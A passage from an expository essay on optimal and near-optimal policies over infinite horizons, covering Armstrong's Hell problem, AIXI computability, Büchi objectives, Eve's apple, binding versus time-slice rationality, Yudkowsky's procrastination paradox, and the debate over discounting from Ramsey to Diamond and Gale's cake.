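An agent can also search for a good policy well or badly. How well it does depends on its method for finding policies, which depends on its method for finding such methods, and so on. Armstrong does not claim to end this regress. He says that dividing the thinking time into hours is only for convenience, and that if an agent decides every second what to do next, thinking for another second will nearly always look best. An agent that knows it would go on thinking forever should value another second of thought the same as never leaving.

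This answer doesn't help a being with unlimited computing power. It could carry out the plan "leave after n days" for any n, so it has infinitely many options and no best one. Armstrong says that God would face this problem too. In his view, the agent has a best policy because it is limited.

The limits must also cover the agent's use of chance. An agent with no memory might be able to choose any probability p and leave Hell with that probability before each day begins. It would stay 1/p − 1 days on average, and its expected total would be the same number of units, which is 99 for p = 0.01 and 999 for p = 0.001. A smaller positive p is always better, but at p = 0 the agent never leaves, so no p is best. Armstrong's answer still holds if a physical agent can set p only to finitely many values.

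### Near-optimal actions and computation

A near-optimal policy can also help when an optimal one exists but no program can compute it, as with Hutter's AIXI when rewards are bounded and discounted. Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI is at least limit computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. They consider this the minimum requirement for a theory of a perfect agent, because a theory that fails it could not guide practical research.

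AIXI as Hutter first defined it for an endless future is not limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Suppose a program calculates increasingly accurate estimates of both values. If the values are 0.5 and 0.6, the program will eventually settle on the better action. If both are 0.5, either action would do, but the program may keep switching between them forever as its estimates change.

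An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε doesn't need to detect ties. It estimates each action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent knows the environment and a computer can simulate it exactly, an optimal policy is limit computable. If the discount weights are also computable, an ordinary program can compute an ε-optimal policy, because it can ignore all rewards after the point where their combined weight becomes negligible.

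The second obstacle is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions. The original definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent takes the second action. Leike and Hutter switch to a definition that counts every reward received, and prove that under this definition an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

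Both changes matter. Under the original definition, even an ε-optimal AIXI can fail to be limit computable, depending on the universal computer used to define it. Under the new definition, Leike and Hutter show only that a machine could approximate an exactly optimal AIXI if it is given the information about which programs halt. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that two agents that seek information instead of reward over a finite horizon also have limit-computable ε-optimal policies.

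### Near-optimal policies that need unlimited memory

Near-optimality can also require more of an agent than any physical agent could provide. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must visit certain states infinitely often, a goal computer scientists call a Büchi objective. In one example, an agent repeatedly leaves its base, each time choosing one of infinitely many routes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On route i, the agent has a (1/2)ⁱ chance of being lost for good, and otherwise it returns to base. The value of a policy is the probability that the agent keeps returning for ever.

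Every route carries some risk, so no policy has a value of 1. But the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by choosing safer routes as time goes on. If it takes route 11 on the first trip, route 12 on the second, and so on, its total risk is less than 1/1024. To do this, it has to keep a count of its trips, which grows without limit.

An agent with finite memory is certain to get lost. If it always takes route 20, its risk on each trip is less than one in a million, but it makes infinitely many trips. More generally, the agent has only finitely many internal states, so its risk per trip never falls below some fixed positive amount. This is true even if it randomises.

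Armstrong's answer is little help here. Every policy that an agent with finite memory can carry out has value 0, so they all tie as its best. The supremum over all policies is 1, so the agent cannot carry out any ε-optimal policy for ε below 1.

Kiefer and colleagues report that when a Büchi objective has an optimal policy, there is one that depends only on the current state. The agent therefore needs memory only when no policy is optimal.

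In an example from the mathematician Theodore Hill, the agent has to balance risk against progress. Route i now leads to a goal with probability (1/2)ⁱ, loses the agent with probability (1/3)ⁱ, and otherwise brings it back to base. The agent must reach goals infinitely often, and it also returns to base after each one. If it takes each route once, it can expect to reach at most one goal in all. If it takes route 1 twice, route 2 four times, route 3 eight times and so on, it can expect about one goal in each later round that it survives, while the risk in each round shrinks. Its chance of never getting lost is about 11%. Starting with round 20 raises this above 99.9%.

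In 1979 Hill asked whether an agent can always get within ε of the supremum for such objectives if it knows only its current state and how many steps it has taken. Kiefer and colleagues show that it cannot. In their example, the agent passes a series of mazes and enters the nth with probability 1/n. It must find prizes in infinitely many mazes, but certain passages carry a small risk of ending the search permanently. A good policy is for the agent to search each maze it enters until it finds a prize, then avoid all risk until the next maze. It can make the total risk as small as it likes by taking no risks in the first mazes.

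To follow this policy, the agent has to remember whether it has already found a prize in the current maze, which an agent that acts on its position alone cannot do. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, an earlier version of the work by Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, proves that such an agent's chance of disaster in any maze is at least 0.008 times its chance of finding a prize there safely. If the agent takes enough risks to find infinitely many prizes, those risks add up to infinity and disaster is certain. Counting steps doesn't help, because in the final version of the example the agent's position already reveals how many steps it has taken.

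The supremum is again 1, and every policy based only on position and step count is worth 0. With one more bit of memory, recording whether the agent has found a prize in the current maze, a policy can come within any ε of the supremum. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a step count and one extra bit are enough to do this for every Büchi objective in an MDP with countably many states.

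## Two disputes that decide between the answers

The first dispute is whether rationality is a standard for each act separately or for whole plans. An agent that settles for 1,000 days in Hell still has to leave when the last day ends, even though one more day would improve its total. If each act is assessed separately, it is hard to see why the agent should leave then. If the standard applies to whole plans, the agent can reply that leaving is part of a good one. Every proposal on which an agent should stop while going on is still better depends on this dispute. The second dispute is whether a reward may count for less merely because it comes later. If it may, an agent can discount later rewards and will usually have a best time to stop.

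### Eve decides piece by piece

Eve is better off taking any given piece of Satan's apple, whichever other pieces she takes, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. So far she has chosen all her pieces at once, but Arntzenius and colleagues also consider a version in which she decides about one piece at a time. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) has Satan offer the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes.

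If Eve makes a mistake, it is not that she forgets about later offers. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with Donald, from another of their puzzles. At each of infinitely many moments within an hour, the Bank of Russia gives him ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. His pile grows by nine each time, but he finishes the hour with nothing because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on. If Donald is going to accept infinitely many later offers, accepting the first gains him nothing, and he would see this if he thought ahead. But piece 1 of the apple is worth having even if Eve takes every other piece.

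What she should do depends partly on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit now to later choices that she cannot then reconsider. If she can, she might bind herself to take the first million pieces and no others. A plan to take one more would be better, so she has no best plan, just as when she chose all at once. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that "What should I do?" then has no single answer. They also consider someone whom God allows to name any finite lifespan. If that person's utility has an upper limit, they offer the vague advice to pick a large number. If it has no limit, they offer only a ranking, in which asking for two years is better than asking for one. They don't think this would paralyse anyone, since a donkey between two equally good bales of hay will go to one of them rather than starve.

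If Eve cannot bind herself, she has to consider how each choice will affect the later ones. If she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. A much weaker belief can be enough. With the values used earlier, piece 10 is worth 1/1024 of a unit and expulsion is a loss of 10 units, so she should refuse piece 10 if taking it would raise her chance of expulsion by more than 1 in 10,240.

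However, the influence has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even very rare lapses would ruin her. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite refusing the first, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. A promise that binds her almost perfectly would fail for the same reason.

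The case is hardest when Eve is sure that none of her choices affects any other. Each piece is then pure gain, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every one and lose the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will still do better to take piece 1,000,001 when Satan offers it.

To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each decides whether she takes one particular piece, and all want what is best for her. Adviser 37 knows he can't change what the others do, so he should advise taking piece 37. The others reason in the same way, and Eve is expelled, although no adviser could have made her better off by choosing differently.

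Adviser 37 might suspect that the others think as he does. If so, refusing his piece would be evidence that they are refusing theirs. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, counts this in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act causes.

They say that Eve is rational but lacks an ability. They also reject special rules for judging whole sequences of choices, arguing that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times. A rule that condemned Eve's sequence without condemning any choice in it would give her no motive to refuse any piece.

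### An agent that knows its later choices

Judging each act separately gives Eve definite advice, however disastrous. It may give an agent at the bounded button no advice at all.

Suppose the agent can foresee what it would do at every step it might reach, and each choice is the best one given the later choices. Such an agent would not press at step 20. Pressing then would be best only if the agent foresaw that it would never press later, because a later press is worth more. But an agent at step 21 that foresees no later press should press immediately, since pressing is worth almost 1 and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting at step 20 would therefore lead to a press at step 21, which is better than pressing at step 20.

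The same argument rules out every other step. The agent cannot foresee never pressing either, because then it should press now. Tossing a coin at some of the steps does not remove the contradiction. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, given continuity, an agent always has a plan that none of its later selves would want to abandon, but the undiscounted button lacks continuity. Armstrong's bargain leads to the same contradiction, because an agent that foresees leaving tomorrow should stay today, and one that foresees never leaving should leave now.

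Eve avoids this contradiction because taking a piece never removes a later choice. But pressing the button ends the problem, so what an agent gives up by pressing depends entirely on what it would otherwise have done.

### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

Meacham thinks that Arntzenius and colleagues dismiss a bad result of their theory too easily. Their defence relies on what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. But an Eve who can bind herself has options that the original Eve lacks, so she faces a different problem, and a good result there does not excuse the theory's bad result in the original problem.

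Meacham compares this defence with one that causal decision theorists have used for a finite problem. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is there and that he should go to Damascus, and likewise if he decides on Damascus. He would have an even chance of survival if he could decide by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham objects that we also want advice for people who have no such coin.

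In a longer version, the man starts halfway between the cities and can turn round at every step. Either city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, in five hours. If he is a causal decision theorist, he walks towards one city until he begins to believe that Death is there, then turns back, and keeps reversing in this way. He wastes four hours in the desert, hungry and thirsty, although he could have foreseen this. So choosing act by act can turn out badly even when nothing in the problem is infinite.

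Meacham replies that an agent's inability to bind itself is not a good excuse, because a theory can do better without that ability. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should find the complete plan that is best by its initial beliefs and values, and do what that plan prescribes for the present situation. The agent therefore does what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham mentions similar proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

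He admits that his theory has drawbacks. Imagine an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will drink if she goes. The best complete plan is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. Under standard decision theory she should stay at home, because she expects to give in and drink.

A more important difficulty here is that Eve has no best plan for the theory to follow. When no option is best, Meacham permits any that is good enough. As he notes, his theory then permits Eve to stop at some point but does not require her to. She could take piece 101 as part of a plan to take 200 pieces, piece 201 as part of a plan to take 300, and so on until she had taken them all. Each choice would belong to some good plan, but the whole sequence would not. To stay in the Garden, she has to keep to the plan she began with. According to Meacham,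 the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen do require her to stop if she has already planned or committed to do so.

### Why a later self should keep to the plan

The best argument for judging acts separately is that having made a plan does not oblige you to carry it out later. DiGiovanni makes this argument in *Against dynamic consistency*, using the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, you today and you tomorrow are different decision-makers, and your later self has to take account of your earlier self only as one agent takes account of another. Forming an intention today does not oblige you tomorrow, just as announcing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. If the two selves do badly together, the fault lies in the earlier self's inability to bind the later one.

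DiGiovanni's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A very good predictor has put $1 million in one box only if it expected you to leave the other box, which contains $1,000. Before you see the boxes, you would like to be someone who leaves the $1,000, but once you can see the $1 million, leaving it makes you $1,000 poorer.

In this example, the later self knows something the earlier self did not. Eve, by contrast, learns nothing between pieces and her desires stay the same, so she cannot say that new evidence has made her plan outdated. This weakens the argument in her case but does not defeat it, because when Satan offers piece 1,000,001, she still wants more apple and can have it without losing anything.

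The question is whether "I decided to stop here, and nothing has changed" gives Eve a reason to stop. Defenders of plans need to argue that the earlier decision is itself a reason at the moment of choice. Showing that people who keep to their plans do better isn't enough, because DiGiovanni agrees that it may be useful to become such a person but denies that this makes each act of keeping to a plan rational.

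Defenders of single acts also have something to explain. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* opens with someone who trades a banana for an apple, then trades back and ends up worse off, without obviously breaking any rule about his attitudes at a single time. The paper describes compelling reasons for and against calling him irrational. If Bartha and colleagues are right that money-pump arguments are invalid unless binding or some form of deliberation can rescue Eve, a foreseeable loss would be weaker evidence of irrationality.

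If the defenders of plans are right, an agent can rationally leave Hell on the day it chose at the start, and Armstrong's advice to resolve on a large number works unchanged, although there is still no best number. If the defenders of single acts are right, settling for a good plan isn't enough, because the agent also needs something that makes it stop, such as a timer that presses the button. Discounting by powers of γ then becomes more attractive, because an agent with γ = 0.9 that plans to press the bounded button at step 3 still prefers to press it when it gets there.

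### Leaving the button to a later self

An agent can delay forever even when waiting doesn't increase the reward, which it did in the problems so far. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They would call him irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that made winning more likely, but didn't form it.

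Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) describes an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. Pressing is worth the same at every step, as in the free-waiting problem, and never pressing is worth nothing. The agent reasons by formal proof, and its rule favours delay. If it can prove that the button will be pressed later, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses.

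At each step, the agent thinks about its next self, which will follow the same rule. There are two possibilities:

1. The next self presses the button.
2. The next self waits, having proved that a press will come later still.

The agent trusts its next self's proofs as much as its own, so it concludes that in the second case the button will be pressed later. It has now proved that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

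Every step of this reasoning is valid if the trust is justified, but nothing justifies it, because each self relies on the next and no self ever acts. A deadline would justify the trust. If step 100 were the last, the self at that step would have nobody to rely on and would press, so the 99 selves before it would have been right to wait.

The free-waiting agent also did nothing for ever, because waiting preserved the value of its position. Yudkowsky's agent, however, falsely believes that it has arranged for the button to be pressed. It gains nothing from delay and has many optimal policies available, but it fails because it trusts itself. Bounding utility or capping the reward would not help, because pressing is already worth a fixed amount. Any discounting would help if the agent maximised discounted value, because pressing now would then be strictly better than pressing later.

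Ordinary mathematical logic prevents an agent from having this much trust. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. That blocks the paradox, but it also stops an agent from approving an equally powerful successor on the grounds that the successor's proofs are reliable. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss both difficulties for AI systems that design their own successors in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). One simple repair is to have each self use a slightly weaker system than the self before it, so that each can trust the next one's proofs. But if the systems are numbered from 100 down to 1, the agent runs out of them after 100 steps.

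The paradox bears on the first dispute because it is easy to detect from the whole plan, since the policy "wait at every step" never includes a press. Someone who judges acts singly can answer that the agent's choices were reasonable given its beliefs, and that the beliefs were at fault. But the agent could have corrected those beliefs only by considering the whole endless sequence, not just its next self.

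### Ramsey's objection to discounting

An agent can avoid much of this trouble by discounting, if it is acceptable to care less about later rewards. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey objected to discounting in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

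Ramsey objects to discounting for lateness alone. He sees no reason to count a later pleasure for less if it is certain to come and will be just as great. Someone who weights all times equally can still accept that a reward is worth less if it may never arrive, and that a dollar may do less good for people who will be richer. They can also use γ as the chance of surviving each step.

Ramsey did not discount, so he had to deal with infinite totals. He assumed there is a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If the shortfalls are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, although the enjoyments have an infinite total. A nation can then compare two such plans by their total shortfalls, which are finite.

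The objection is strongest when each time step is a generation. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* notes that fairness and sustainability concerns have traditionally ruled out both discounting and average reward in that case. Within one life, the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit, so preferring earlier pleasures is not unfair to anyone else, though a follower of Ramsey could still call the preference a mistake.

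### What Koopmans and Diamond showed

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out conditions for ranking endless streams without assuming impatience, and proved that any ranking that meets them must be impatient at least some of the time. One is the delay condition that Jonsson also uses, under which postponing two streams by one step does not change how they rank. Another is continuity, which requires that a very small change in a stream not make a large difference to its place in the ranking. In 1972 Koopmans gave conditions under which the ranking must be a discounted sum.

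Suppose, as a simple case, that a ranking adds up the rewards after multiplying each by a weight that depends on its date. The delay condition requires the weights to be powers of a fixed number γ, as in Strotz's result. If γ were 1 or more, a tiny reward at every step would add up to an infinite total and could outweigh any finite loss today. Continuity rules this out, so γ must be less than 1.

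Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) brings out the conflict with equal treatment. No complete ranking of endless streams can be continuous, count every improvement as an improvement, and treat all periods alike. One version of the argument needs only a single unit of reward:

1. A stream with 1 unit at the first step and nothing afterwards is better than a stream of zeros.
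2. Equal treatment lets us move the unit to step 2, step 1,000 or any later step without making the stream worse.
3. As the unit moves later, the stream agrees with the stream of zeros for longer and longer.
4. If streams that agree for long enough count as close, continuity makes the stream of zeros at least as good as the stream with the unit, which contradicts the first point.

The moving unit is another instance of the free-waiting problem. Continuity here means continuity at infinity, which an agent that treats all steps alike cannot satisfy.

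Economists usually state Diamond's theorem with a weaker kind of continuity, under which two streams are close only if their rewards are close at every step. A stream with one unit at some step is then never close to a stream of zeros, so the short argument fails and the proof has to be longer. But undiscounted criteria violate this kind of continuity too. Suppose one stream pays 1 unit now and nothing afterwards, while another pays nothing now and 0.001 units at every later step. The second stream's total catches up after 1,000 payments and then stays ahead. The same happens eventually with any positive payment, however small. With payments of 0 the first stream is better, so an arbitrarily small change at each step reverses the ranking.

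A defender of equal treatment can reply that this is right, because the change affects infinitely many steps, so there is no reason to expect its total effect to be small even though it is small at each step. Koopmans and Diamond prove that several attractive conditions conflict, and leave open which one to give up. The delay condition is compatible with equal treatment, since the overtaking criterion satisfies it while treating all steps alike. That criterion gives up continuity and completeness.

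Giving up continuity has a price, because the agent loses the general guarantee of an optimal policy, although Blackwell's theorem still covers finite MDPs.

### Gale's cake

The mathematician David Gale gave a simple example in the 1960s. Someone has one cake, which never goes stale, and will live for ever. Eating an amount c in a day gives a utility of √c, so a second slice on the same day adds less than the first. An equal share for N days is 1/N a day, which has a utility of √(1/N), and the total over N days is

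N × √(1/N) = √N.

| Days | Cake per day | Utility per day | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Endless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the cake last longer is always better. But as N grows, the amount eaten on any given day shrinks towards zero, so the limit policy is never to eat any cake. As with the button, the limit policy is worth nothing even though the policies approaching it keep getting better.

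The eater can do better than any row of the table by choosing unequal shares. If the portions are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the first day gets about 61% of the cake and every later day gets some. The daily utilities are then in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, but the running total grows very slowly. It takes about 209,000 days to reach 10, which the equal plan for 100 days reaches on day 100.

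No plan is best when plans are compared by their running totals of utility. Infinitely many equal, positive shares would need an infinite cake, so either every share is zero, which is easy to improve on, or two days get different shares. Evening out those two shares uses no extra cake and raises their combined utility. For example, shares of 0.09 and 0.01 have a combined utility of 0.4, while two shares of 0.05 have about 0.447. The new plan's running total is higher from the later of the two days onwards, so every plan is overtaken by another.

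Other undiscounted answers do no better here. Every plan has a long-run average of 0, so never eating is optimal under the average-reward criterion. Ramsey's method measures shortfalls from a steady positive rate of enjoyment, so it doesn't help either, because no plan comes close to such a rate.

A discounting eater does have a best plan: eat a fraction 1 − γ² of the remaining cake each day, which is 19% for γ = 0.9 and about 2% for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, half the cake is gone after 35 days, and less than a thousandth remains after a year. If each day were a generation, the first 35 generations would eat half the cake, and Ramsey's objection applies to this kind of outcome.

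### Rankings that nobody can write down

Someone who rejects discounting but wants to rank every pair of streams must first decide how far equal treatment of times should allow rewards to be rearranged. Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, asks whether utilitarianism can tell two actions apart if both produce an infinite total. He compares reading one book a day for ever with reading two. The comparison is easiest if the books are numbered and the slower reader reads only the even-numbered ones, because the faster reader then reads all of those and others.

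Vallentyne notes that economists had already found a conflict between complete impartiality and the principle that more is better. If we raise the first 0 in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... to 1, the new stream is better, since nothing else has changed. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging infinitely many entries. If such rearrangements never made a difference, the two streams would be equally good. Defenders of equal treatment therefore usually allow only finitely many rewards to change places.

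Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking does exist with this restriction. His proof used the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. William Zame, in *Can Intergenerational Equity Be Operationalized?* (2007), and Luc Lauwers, in a 2010 paper, showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly.

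Suppose a fair coin toss determines each entry in two streams of 0s and 1s. Swapping finitely many entries doesn't change how the ranking orders the streams, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, the probability that it puts the first above the second is either 0 or 1. The probability that it puts the second above the first must be the same, because both streams are generated in the same way. These probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0. A complete ranking must therefore rank the streams as equal with probability 1.

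Suppose we change the first entry of the second stream from 0 to 1. The new stream is just as typical a result of the coin tosses, so it also ties with the first stream. But it is better than the stream it replaced, which is a contradiction, because two streams that tie with the same third stream must tie with each other. The argument assumes only that the event defined by the ranking has a probability. Events without a probability can exist, but proving that they do requires the axiom of choice, so a ranking that avoids the contradiction cannot be described explicitly.

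Partial rankings avoid the contradiction by leaving some pairs of streams unranked. With probability 1, the overtaking criterion ranks neither of two random streams above the other, because the lead in total reward keeps switching between them forever. Average overtaking and the 0-discount criterion still rank all the streams that stationary policies produce in finite MDPs, which covers much of what agents need. The pairs they leave unranked involve irregular patterns that never repeat, and few practical choices depend on those.

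At the button, in the training problem and in Armstrong's bargain, overtaking ranks any two pressing times, training lengths or departure days, and it always puts the later or longer one higher. The agent therefore has no best policy, and filling in the missing comparisons would not provide one, because a complete ranking that agreed with overtaking in these cases would also have no best policy. The non-constructibility results limit undiscounted theories in general, but they are not a reason for an agent at the button to discount.

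An independent argument that rational rankings must be continuous would settle the second dispute in favour of discounting, or something close to it. So would a reason to value a reward less just because it comes later, apart from risk and changing circumstances. If neither can be found, Ramsey's objection stands, and γ is justified only as a probability of survival or as a convenience in calculation. Average overtaking and Blackwell optimality would then be the natural criteria for finite MDPs, and the agent in Gale's cake-eating problem would have to accept a good plan, not an optimal one.

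Bounding utility does less to avoid this dispute than it seems to. Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee of an optimal policy for AIXI requires a utility function that is continuous over whole histories. By the moving-unit argument, such a function cannot both assign higher utility to every improvement and treat all steps alike. An agent with a continuous utility function must give some later rewards less weight than earlier ones, even if its definition includes no discount factor.
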